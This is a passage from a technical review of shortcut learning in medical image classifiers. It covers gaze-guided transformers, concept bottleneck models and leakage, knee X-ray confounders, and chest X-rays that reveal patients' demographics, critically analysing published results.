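Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, hid the ignored parts. Their network, EG-ViT, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches that exchange information over a series of layers. During training it works as follows:

1. The network divides the image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, or 196 in total.
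2. The training program shrinks the heat map to the same grid and finds the 49 patches with the most gaze.
3. It removes the other 147 patches before the first layer.
4. Before the last layer, it adds the original information from all 196 patches back in, so that the network keeps some sense of the whole image.

The last step weakens the protection against shortcuts, because a side marker that the radiologist ignored can still affect the diagnosis through the final layer.

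According to Wu and colleagues, EG-ViT uses gaze only in training. The mask adds no weights to the network, so the same network can process all the patches of a new image without an eye tracker. But without the mask, any shortcut in the new image stays visible, and Wu and colleagues warn that the network may still rely on it.

Ma and colleagues tested EG-ViT on two public datasets. INbreast has 410 mammograms, which they sorted into normal breasts, benign masses and cancers, and one radiologist supplied the gaze data. The other dataset was a set of 1,170 chest X-rays from SIIM-ACR, 268 of them with a collapsed lung, for which Saab and colleagues had recorded the gaze of three radiologists. ViT-S is an ordinary transformer of the same size as EG-ViT, and ViT-B is a larger one:

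| Network | Mammograms, accuracy | Mammograms, AUROC | Collapsed lung, accuracy | Collapsed lung, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 0.946 | 69.2% | 0.693 |
| ViT-S | 83.1% | 0.854 | 81.2% | 0.745 |
| ViT-B | 88.0% | 0.909 | 86.0% | 0.867 |
| EG-ViT | 92.8% | 0.942 | 85.6% | 0.741 |

Adding gaze data made the small transformer, ViT-S, more accurate on mammograms, but the resulting model, EG-ViT, was only about as accurate as ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 83 images, of which EG-ViT classified 77 correctly, ResNet-50 76 and ViT-S 69. The test was easier than screening because the team cropped the images and centred each crop on the mass if there was one.

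On chest X-rays, accuracy rose but the AUROC did not. The ResNet-50 result is too poor to be a useful comparison, since labelling every lung healthy would be right 77% of the time. Wu and colleagues later got 84.0% from the same design on this dataset. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in the journal version that their model outperformed every baseline, but in the 2022 results ViT-B did better on the X-rays.

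None of these tests removed or reversed a shortcut. Ma and colleagues split each dataset at random, so any shortcut in the training data would also have worked in the test data. Their evidence about shortcuts comes from inspecting Grad-CAM maps of the 410 mammograms. They judged that gaze had corrected the map in 151 cases and strengthened its focus on relevant tissue in another 113. Scoring SIIM-ACR patients with and without chest drains separately would have been a better test, because drains are a known shortcut in that dataset.

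### Predicting where a radiologist would look

The same group soon tried to do without recorded gaze, which they described as time-consuming to collect and sometimes impractical. In *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a second network to predict visual saliency, meaning how strongly each part of an image attracts a person's eye. This network had already been trained on the gaze of people looking at everyday photographs, and the team trained it further on radiologists' gaze. They used its predictions to choose which image patches to keep. Because human gaze can mislead, they applied this mask to only about half of the training batches.

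The AUROC rose for all three sizes of transformer on both medical datasets, by 0.02 to 0.03 on mammograms and 0.02 to 0.08 on collapsed lungs. These gains are more consistent than those from EG-ViT, but the test images again came from the same datasets as the training images. The baselines also differed a lot between the two papers. ViT-S without guidance scored 83.1% on INbreast in the first and 91.6% in the second, a difference almost as large as the gain that the first paper attributed to gaze.

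Ma and colleagues also measured the share of images for which Grad-CAM highlighted something unrelated to the diagnosis, which they called the percentage of shortcut learning. For the largest transformer on mammograms, this percentage fell from 43.9% to 19.0%. However, it does not reliably track performance. When they made masks from the network's own Grad-CAM maps, the mammogram AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.924, but the percentage of shortcut learning also rose, from 50.0% to 56.8%. They recommend testing on several datasets to catch shortcuts, which would be more informative than counting Grad-CAM maps.

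### Gaze in a graph network

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *GazeGNN*, argue that using gaze only in training makes networks fragile, because every radiologist searches differently. They instead fed the gaze data into a graph neural network, which links similar patches of an image and passes information along the links. On chest X-rays that were normal or showed heart failure or pneumonia, GazeGNN reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 77.6% to 78.5% for three other gaze methods that the team retrained. The team saved the version of the network that did best on the test images, which inflates the scores. The gaze data may also reveal the radiologist's own diagnosis, because a radiologist who notices pneumonia will probably look at it for longer. The team tested robustness by adding random noise to the images, which does not remove a shortcut.

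Wu and colleagues' network, GD-ViG, avoids the need for a radiologist by predicting the gaze map from the image. It then links each patch i to the patches j with the smallest distance:

distance = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 3 · (gᵢ − gⱼ)² · gᵢ

Here x is a patch's features and g is its predicted gaze. If patch i has a gaze value of 0.9 and patch j has 0.1, the gaze term adds 3 × 0.64 × 0.9 = 1.73 to the distance. If the two gaze values are swapped, it adds only 0.19. A patch that radiologists would study therefore tends not to take information from patches they would ignore.

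Wu and colleagues compared several designs with and without gaze. In this table, each arrow runs from the network without gaze to the one with it:

| Network | Collapsed lung, accuracy | Collapsed lung, AUROC | Heart failure and pneumonia, accuracy | Heart failure and pneumonia, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with a gaze penalty | 84.0% → 83.2% | 0.858 → 0.703 | 72.9% → 78.5% | 0.864 → 0.864 |
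| EG-ViT | 83.6% → 85.6% | 0.842 → 0.753 | 70.1% → 77.6% | 0.854 → 0.855 |
| GD-ViG | 83.2% → 87.2% | 0.849 → 0.870 | 75.7% → 85.0% | 0.857 → 0.886 |

Only GD-ViG improved on every measure. For collapsed lungs, the two older methods made the AUROC much worse, although EG-ViT's accuracy rose. As with the explanation penalties for skin images, the team's own method did best, so the comparison needs the same caution. This study also tested only on images from the training sources and again used Grad-CAM maps as its evidence about shortcuts.

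### Several readers and two outside datasets

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, October 2026) was a stronger test. The researchers used gaze data from five radiologists and three residents who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, they darkened the parts of the X-ray that the reader had not looked at. They trained networks on these images to grade the severity of lung disease, then froze most of each network and retrained its final layers on the complete X-rays. They used seven network designs and ten training runs for each.

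On 2,897 X-rays from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, gaze from groups of three to eight readers raised the F1 score by 5 to 7 percentage points. Gaze from a single reader had no statistically significant effect. The team then tested the networks, without retraining, on two outside datasets, where the task was to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones. These are the average AUROCs:

| Gaze used in training | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | MIMIC-Eye |
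|---|---|---|
| None | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| One reader (average) | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| Three residents | 0.707 | 0.670 |
| Five radiologists | 0.708 | 0.665 |
| All eight | 0.730 | 0.682 |

All the groups helped on the first dataset, but on the second none made a significant difference, and single readers made the results worse. The reader whose gaze had helped most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside datasets, so a hospital could not use its own results to choose the best reader. Results also depended on the network. Most convolutional designs improved at Emory, but the vision transformer got worse on every measure.

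Even the gains may not come from gaze, because the networks without gaze had only their final layers trained, while the others had all their weights retrained first. Eight readers also supplied eight times as many training images as one. The number of images is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents but produced a slightly smaller gain at Emory. The comparison lacks a network fully retrained on the same X-rays without masks, or with masks that ignore the readers' gaze.

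### CheXthought

Sharma and colleagues collected much more data by tracking cursors instead of eye movements. For CheXthought, published in April 2026, 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries read 50,312 chest X-rays in a web browser, explaining their reasoning aloud while dragging the cursor over the areas they were considering. The dataset contains 103,592 of these explanations and 6.6 million cursor positions. Cursor movements are more deliberate than eye movements and miss the rapid jumps of a visual search. Reading this way also takes more effort than ordinary reading. The explanations averaged 6.9 minutes each, or about 12,000 hours in total.

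To isolate the effect of the attention data, the team trained two versions of the same vision-language model, one on the written explanations alone and the other on the explanations and the cursor positions. On 300 new X-rays, they compared each model's Grad-CAM maps with the areas that readers had traced. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, was 0.083 without the attention data and −0.004 with it. The match improved for some findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but worsened for collapsed lungs, pneumonia, enlarged hearts and two others. Training on radiologists' attention therefore did not reliably bring the model's attention closer to theirs.

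Diagnostic accuracy did improve. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 600 X-rays from the NIH and MIMIC-CXR, neither of which had supplied training images:

| Test images (150 in each group) | Explanations only | Explanations and attention |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, normal | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| NIH, abnormal | 52.7% | 59.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR, normal | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR, abnormal | 45.3% | 49.3% |
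| All | 52.3% | 62.7% |

The model trained with attention data classified about 62 more X-rays correctly, and 50 of these were normal images from MIMIC-CXR, so most of the gain came from fewer false positives at one outside source. The model could have relied less on a shortcut, but it could also have become less likely to label any image from that source as diseased.

Another experiment tested more directly whether the models used the right part of the image. When the team blacked out the area that should contain a finding, the model trained with attention data still reported the finding in 4% of cases, compared with 6% for the model trained on explanations alone. This difference could easily be chance. The rate was 19.6% for the original model, before either kind of training, so the explanations seem to account for most of the improvement. When given no image at all, every model still reported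 findings every time.

### What gaze measures

Radiologists look at many things that turn out not to matter. *From Gaze to Insight* (2025) attributes some fixations to searching, fatigue or habit, and notes that knowing where experts look does not explain why a region is important. Radiologists can also notice a finding without dwelling on it. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers located 57% of cancers within the first second. A heat map based on viewing time may therefore give less weight to an obvious cancer than to a harmless spot that took longer to rule out.

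Looking at healthy areas can be useful too. In CheXthought, readers whose cursors covered the most of the chest agreed with the original radiology report 78.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for those who covered the least. A mask that keeps only the most-viewed quarter of an image removes much of the healthy area that readers checked.

Gaze maps may also contain less information about each patient than they seem to. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) analysed five radiologists' readings of 41 chest X-rays and found that the radiologists consistently looked longest at the centre of the chest. A gaze mask could therefore help mainly by removing the edges of the image, where side markers tend to be. Researchers could check this by comparing the patient's own gaze mask with a fixed central mask or with one made from gaze recorded for a different patient.

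Neither a gaze-based mask nor a central mask, which would need no eye tracker, would reliably remove a chest drain. CheXthought readers traced medical devices, including tubes and pacemakers, among their first four points in 65% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% for pneumonia. Radiologists have good reason to check that a drain is in the right place, so a network trained on what they look at will often receive the drain too.

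## Knee X-rays: predicting through named clinical findings

Marked regions and eye movements guide where a network looks, but not what it looks for. Even an X-ray of just the knee contains clues to much besides the state of the joint. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) took more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They trained networks to predict from the X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer, which should have been impossible. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. ZME Science reported these figures as accuracies of 63% and 73%, a different measure.

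Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the researchers do not believe diet shows in the knee, but also rule out "mere chance". The networks probably detected other facts in the X-rays that are related to diet. Networks identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. They could also identify the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the image. A network that recognised a single yes-or-no trait would reach an AUROC of 0.63 only if the trait were 26 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, and 0.73 only if the difference were 46 points. The networks therefore probably combined several clues.

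Removing the clues did not help much. Hill said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that when the team prevented a network from learning one clue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. He and his colleagues caution that a network's ability to learn a variable does not prove that it uses that variable in another task. The same caveat applies to the pneumonia networks that could identify the hospital.

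### Routing the diagnosis through findings

If a network replaces each forbidden shortcut with another, experts may do better to list the features it is allowed to use. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this by splitting the network into two parts:

prediction = f( g(x) )

The first part, g, turns the image x into a score for each concept, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint space. The second part, f, receives only these scores and predicts the diagnosis. A scanner mark can therefore affect the diagnosis only by changing a concept score. A radiologist can correct a wrong score, such as one for an apparent bone spur that is really an artefact, and f then predicts the diagnosis again from the corrected scores.

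Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The task was to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe arthritis looks on an X-ray, which here ran from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also scored ten findings in each knee, and these served as the concepts. The team trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the images, and f learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own concept scores.
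- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, with a loss equal to the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The table gives the typical size of the errors on held-out images (the root mean square error). For the ordinary network, the team tried to recover the concepts afterwards with a simple classifier:

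| Training | Error in the grade | Error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary, with concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | not given |

Predicting the grade only through ten findings was no worse than predicting it directly, and two of the three versions did slightly better. Much of that improvement may come from the additional labels, because a network that learned the findings as an extra task, but could ignore them when predicting the grade, did almost as well. The sequential bottleneck also matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data.

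Replacing two of the predicted concept scores with the radiologists' scores also helped, reducing the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. All the test images came from the same study as the training images, so the knee results do not show whether a bottleneck protects against shortcuts.

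### Birds on new backgrounds

For a test of robustness, Koh and colleagues turned to photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own kind of place, so the background indicated the species. In the test, they shuffled the places among the species. These are the shares of birds that each network misidentified:

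| Training | Original photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck models did worse than the ordinary network on the original photographs but much better when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that several species share each attribute. Birds with black wings, for example, appear against many backgrounds during training, so no single background predicts black wings.

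The backgrounds still contained all the information needed to predict the attributes. Every bird of a species had the same attribute labels, and each species appeared against its own kind of place, so a network could have memorised which places go with black wings. The bottleneck made the shortcut harder to learn but did not remove it, which may partly explain why almost half of the predictions were still wrong.

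Medical diagnoses often lack even this protection. When there are only two classes, ill and healthy, a finding such as cloudy lungs can be almost as closely linked to the hospital as the diagnosis is. If the link is perfect, as in the earlier example of underspecification, g can learn the shortcut instead of the finding and still make no training errors. The diagnosis then depends on a shortcut that is labelled as a medical finding. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a network more robust.

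### Taking the findings from medical texts

One way to keep the shortcut out of the concepts is to learn them from other data. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, did this with a method called KnoBo, which also takes the list of concepts from medical literature. For chest X-rays it works as follows:

1. A search program uses the names of the diagnoses to find relevant passages in 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.
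2. The language model GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", which asks about a hazy area in the lung. Each question must concern something visible in the image and must not name the diagnosis.
3. The new questions become search terms, and the process repeats until there are about 200 questions.
4. For each question, a second language model reads 2,000 radiologists' reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection and infers the answers. A simple classifier then learns to answer the question from the X-rays that belong to those reports. The team keeps the 150 questions with the most accurate classifiers.
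5. A final layer learns to combine the 150 answers into a diagnosis.

The final layer also has a penalty for using a concept in the wrong direction:

total loss = ordinary loss + average of | tanh(w) − w* |

Here w is the weight that connects a concept to a diagnosis. The target w* is +1 if a language model predicts that the concept supports the diagnosis and −1 if it predicts the opposite. Tanh compresses the weight to between −1 and 1. If the target is +1, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the sum before averaging, while a weight of −1 adds 1.76.

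No collection of skin images with doctors' reports was available, so a version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote captions for 56,590 pictures from the ISIC archive.

Yang and colleagues built ten datasets with a deliberate shortcut. In each, all the training images of one class came from one group of patients and all the images of the other class from another group. The test images had the opposite arrangement. For chest X-rays, the groups differed in sex, age, race, body position or the dataset that supplied the images. For skin lesions, they differed in sex, age, skin colour, location on the body or hospital. The team also used ten datasets with no added shortcut. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would give 50% on the aligned and misaligned images:

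| Method | Chest, aligned | Chest, misaligned | Chest, no added shortcut | Skin, aligned | Skin, misaligned | Skin, no added shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Frozen transformer, new final layer | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| The same after training on the concept data | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
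| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo was more accurate than the fully trained transformer on misaligned images, by 41.8 percentage points for chest X-rays and 22.9 for skin lesions. Without an added shortcut, it lost little accuracy on chest X-rays but about 6 points on skin lesions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the smaller and poorer set of skin captions. They chose the final version of each network using only images that had the same shortcut as the training data. In several of the studies of saliency and explanation penalties, this choice had required misaligned images.

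The network in the third row of the table helps separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the data. It learned from the same images and concept labels as KnoBo, but its final layer could use any of its features. On misaligned chest X-rays it reached 55.1% accuracy, so most of the gain over the frozen transformer came without a bottleneck. On skin lesions, the bottleneck added more than the concept data did. When the team added an unrestricted path to the diagnosis that bypassed KnoBo's concepts, accuracy on misaligned chest X-rays fell to 30.6%, about the same as with no concepts.

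The averages also hide some failures. KnoBo's accuracy on misaligned chest X-rays was 78.6% when the shortcut was sex and 79.0% when it was race. But it was only 52.3% when the shortcut was the source of the images, and it was worse than guessing for body position (45.3%) and age (38.8%). In these cases, even correct answers to the medical questions may reveal the shortcut. For example, the heart looks larger in an X-ray taken from the front of a patient who is lying down, and some findings become more common with age.

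The medical literature seems to have contributed little to accuracy. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without any documents, average accuracy on the chest datasets with a shortcut was 72.9%, compared with 74.3% with PubMed documents and 72.0% with textbooks. These figures average the aligned and misaligned images. On skin lesions, GPT-4 alone scored 78.4% and PubMed 78.3%. The documents still let a doctor check where a question came from.

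Some of the questions are also very close to the diagnosis. One of them, "Is there lung collapse?", came from the search term "atelectasis", which means the collapse of part or all of a lung. Atelectasis was one of the two diagnoses in three of the chest datasets with a shortcut. If the final list for those tests included such a question, the system effectively had a detector for the diagnosis, learned at another hospital. This could be useful in practice, but it would be a different explanation for the gain than reasoning through several separate findings.

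### Later work on concepts

Papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the approach and find limits to it, but they study other methods, so they do not replicate KnoBo's results. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a looser method that pulls a network's internal features towards clinical concepts without forcing every prediction through them. The method improved performance under distribution shifts on an artificial dataset and on images of diabetic eye disease.

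Doctors' corrections may help less at a new hospital than the knee experiment suggested. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that correcting concept scores does not consistently improve performance on medical images from outside the training distribution.

Concepts can also expose a shortcut in an existing model. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays in CheXpert. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Like a chest drain, these wires and leads show that a doctor was already concerned about the patient.

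Some newer methods build a bottleneck by copying an existing network, so experts don't have to label concepts. The copy may also inherit the network's shortcuts, as *AnyBottle* (2026) warns about its own method. In that paper's experiments, an automated agent named the concepts without requiring a person to check them, so a medical-sounding name would not be evidence that the concept responds to the disease.

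### Accurate concepts with hidden information

A concept score can be accurate and still carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. Suppose 100 knees have a bone spur, of which 80 have severe arthritis, and another 100 have no spur, of which 20 have severe arthritis. A person who knows only whether there is a spur can be right about the severity in at most 80% of cases. Now suppose that g produces these scores for the concept "bone spur":

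| Knee | Number of knees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spur, severe arthritis | 80 | 0.9 |
| Spur, no severe arthritis | 20 | 0.8 |
| No spur, severe arthritis | 20 | 0.2 |
| No spur, no severe arthritis | 80 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, every prediction about the spur is correct. But f receives the exact scores, which separate the severe cases from the others perfectly, so its accuracy can be 100%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this surplus:

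leakage = max( accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0 )

In the example it is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, the measure that G-AUDIT uses for the skin datasets. A concept leaks information about the diagnosis if its score contains more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept contains 0.28 bits and the score 1 bit.

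The difference between 0.8 and 0.9 could reflect real evidence, such as the size of the spur. It could also reflect the scanner, if severe cases tended to come from one machine. The system would then fail when the link between scanner and severity reversed, even though its predictions about spurs remained correct.

Leakage can also make a doctor's corrections harmful. If a radiologist confirms a spur by setting its score to 1, she also erases any other information the score contained. In the knee experiment, when Koh and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck with little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing its concept scores with the correct values slightly increased the error in the predicted grade.

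One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it on, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, this would reduce accuracy from 100% to 80%. Training f on the true concepts, as in Koh and colleagues' independent version, also prevents it from learning a hidden code. Neither remedy helps if the scanner causes g to report a spur that is not there. Many systems still pass on unrounded scores. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), for example, uses predicted probabilities for the diagnosis and yes-or-no values only for evaluation. This makes leakage possible but does not prove that it occurs.

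Researchers have proposed several tests for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least related to the diagnosis and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on their predicted scores. If the second classifier predicts the diagnosis better, the scores must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate this extra information directly. However, they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the choice of classifier.

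*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler check, shuffling the concepts to see whether accuracy falls to chance. On everyday photographs, an earlier method that needs no concept labels leaked strongly, while the paper's new method showed no sign of leakage. None of these tests can show whether the extra information is a shortcut or real evidence.

### A blacklist for two bowel diseases

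Experts can also let a network choose its own features and then rule some out. Lu, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Building a trustworthy AI differential diagnosis application for Crohn’s disease*, using a network to distinguish Crohn's disease from intestinal tuberculosis. The two diseases look very similar through an endoscope but need different treatment. The network's input was doctors' written descriptions of the bowel, not the images. The data covered 1,271 patients at one Beijing hospital, 875 with Crohn's disease and 396 with tuberculosis.

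The team used integrated gradients to find the phrases that contributed most to each diagnosis, and doctors reviewed the results. Some phrases were real signs, such as "linear ulcer". Others gave the answer away, such as "after treatment for Crohn's disease", or were routine wording about inserting the endoscope. The doctors put unwanted phrases on a blacklist, and the team retrained the network with an explanation penalty:

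total loss = ordinary loss + (λ / number of words) · Σ (contribution of each blacklisted word)²

Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test reports (from 0.84 to 0.83), but it rose from 0.50 to 0.70 on a "noisy" set. The retrained network was also the only one for which "cobblestone-like", a specific sign of Crohn's disease, ranked among the important phrases. The other networks may have given it little weight because few patients have it.

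The improvement on noisy data is difficult to interpret. The article does not describe the noise, and the published figures are inconsistent. The retrained network reportedly identified 83% of the Crohn's cases and 71% of the tuberculosis cases, so its overall accuracy must be between 71% and 83% and cannot be the published 70%. If the noisy set had the same mix of patients as the whole dataset, always answering "Crohn's disease" would have been right 69% of the time.

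The blacklist was also incomplete. After retraining, the important phrases for Crohn's disease still included "reexamination after treatment", which suggests that the patient already had a diagnosis. Reviewing phrases is much quicker than labelling every report, but it works only for clues that doctors recognise and decide to exclude. Reviewing is also easier with text than with images, where a shortcut may be a change in brightness that has no name.

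### Pain that the standard findings miss

A list of permitted concepts can leave out real evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most lists are incomplete in practice, so an accurate model needs some leakage. He calls this leakage benign if the model also performs well after a person has corrected all its concepts. He considers shortcuts a legitimate concern, but one that applies to deep networks in general. In medicine, the case for allowing unnamed features depends on whether the standard findings miss something important.

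For knees, there is good evidence that they do. Emma Pierson, one of Koh's co-authors, and a different group of colleagues published a study in 2021 using the same 36,369 observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They trained a network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

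Black patients in the study reported much more pain than other patients, by an average of 10.6 points on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 16.2. Their knees may have been in worse condition, or factors outside the knee, such as stress, may have made the same condition more painful. Earlier research had seemed to support the second explanation, because the gap remained large among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade.

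Pierson's team repeated that comparison and then used the network's score in place of the grade. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of it. Among patients with the same network score, it was 6.1 points, so the score explained 43%. The results for income and education were similar:

| Pain gap | Explained by the standard grade | Explained by the network's score |
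|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Less and more education | 8% | 30% |

The network's scores therefore reflected something in the X-rays that the grade did not capture. The grade and the other findings radiologists commonly record accounted for only 73% of the variation in those scores. Researchers developed the grading system decades ago in white British populations, which may be why it misses some causes of pain in other patients. A concept bottleneck would miss those causes too, even if it predicted the grade perfectly.

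The beer and beans experiment, which used X-rays from the same source, suggests another explanation. If a network can recognise a patient's race, it could predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. The score would then reproduce the racial gap while appearing to explain it. Pierson's team checked for this. The score still predicted pain after they accounted for race and socioeconomic status, and it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group. They found no evidence that the network relied on image artefacts or on features specific to one clinic.

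These checks show that the score contains more than the patient's race, but they don't rule out that race contributed to the 43%. The team also trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. Its score still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or about 21%. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson's team concludes that diverse data helped the network learn causes of pain that are more common in Black patients. That is plausible, though some of the improvement could come from recognising race.

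The finding could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. In a simulation, the team selected patients with severe pain and severe arthritis, measuring arthritis severity first by the grade and then by the network's score. Using the score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for possible surgery from 11% to 22%. The simulation does not show that the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

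The network was still a weak predictor of any one patient's pain. It explained 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade. Nobody had tested the network on patients outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Pierson's team also could not determine which features of the knee it used, so radiologists could not add the missing findings to their list.

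## Fluid in the lungs: features borrowed from a related diagnosis

Experts can choose a related diagnosis and let the network reuse the features it learned for that one. A failing heart is often enlarged and can cause fluid to build up in the lungs, so features that reveal an enlarged heart should also help detect the fluid. Experts do not have to list every permitted finding, mark regions or label individual findings, and the features can include signs that have no name. Borrowing features protects against a shortcut only if those features do not contain it, which is hard to ensure because a chest X-ray reveals so much about the patient.

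### What a chest X-ray reveals about the patient

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe an X-ray cannot show. On chest X-rays from other hospitals, the networks had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The team found no simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and build reached only 0.65. Networks still recognised race after the team removed the brightest pixels, which show bone, or filtered the images until a person could make out no anatomy. One ninth of the image was usually enough, so masking part of the X-ray would not hide this information.

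Other kinds of image may reveal less about patients' demographics. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at more than one institution, but that predictions of race carried over poorly between institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

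*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) tested a wider range of attributes in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and in two large public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Networks identified sex with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in all three datasets. Among the patients with respiratory failure, the AUROC was 0.97 for having a pacemaker, 0.91 for obesity and 0.72 for being 63 or older. The AUROC for age was higher in the public datasets, at 0.90 and 0.95.

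Their AUROC for race was only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that pretraining on other X-ray datasets may have lowered it. The small sample seems a more likely reason, because only 9% of the patients were Black and the confidence interval was 0.54 to 0.79.

Jabbour and colleagues also used MIMIC-CXR images to predict whether patients had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUROC of 0.70. Age alone predicted it equally well, so the network may simply have estimated age. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar signal in X-rays that showed no disease. A 2025 version of the paper gives AUROCs of about 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert, and a separate analysis in it suggests that age, race and sex are unlikely to explain them.

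### Corrections that worked at only one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether networks trained to detect disease pick up these attributes too. They trained thousands of networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. They then froze each network's features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, sex and race from them. The features contained substantial information about all three, although the networks had never received these labels.

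A network can hold information without using it, so the team also compared error rates between groups. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Networks whose features revealed more about age tended to have larger gaps (correlation 0.81). This suggests that the networks used age as a shortcut, but a gap can also arise because a disease is harder to see in one group.

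Several corrections narrowed the gaps on new images from the same source without lowering the AUROC much. They included group distributionally robust optimisation (one of the methods for chest drains) and adversarial training that makes an attribute hard to predict from the features. But the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute that Yang and colleagues examined, networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the two gaps were only weakly related.

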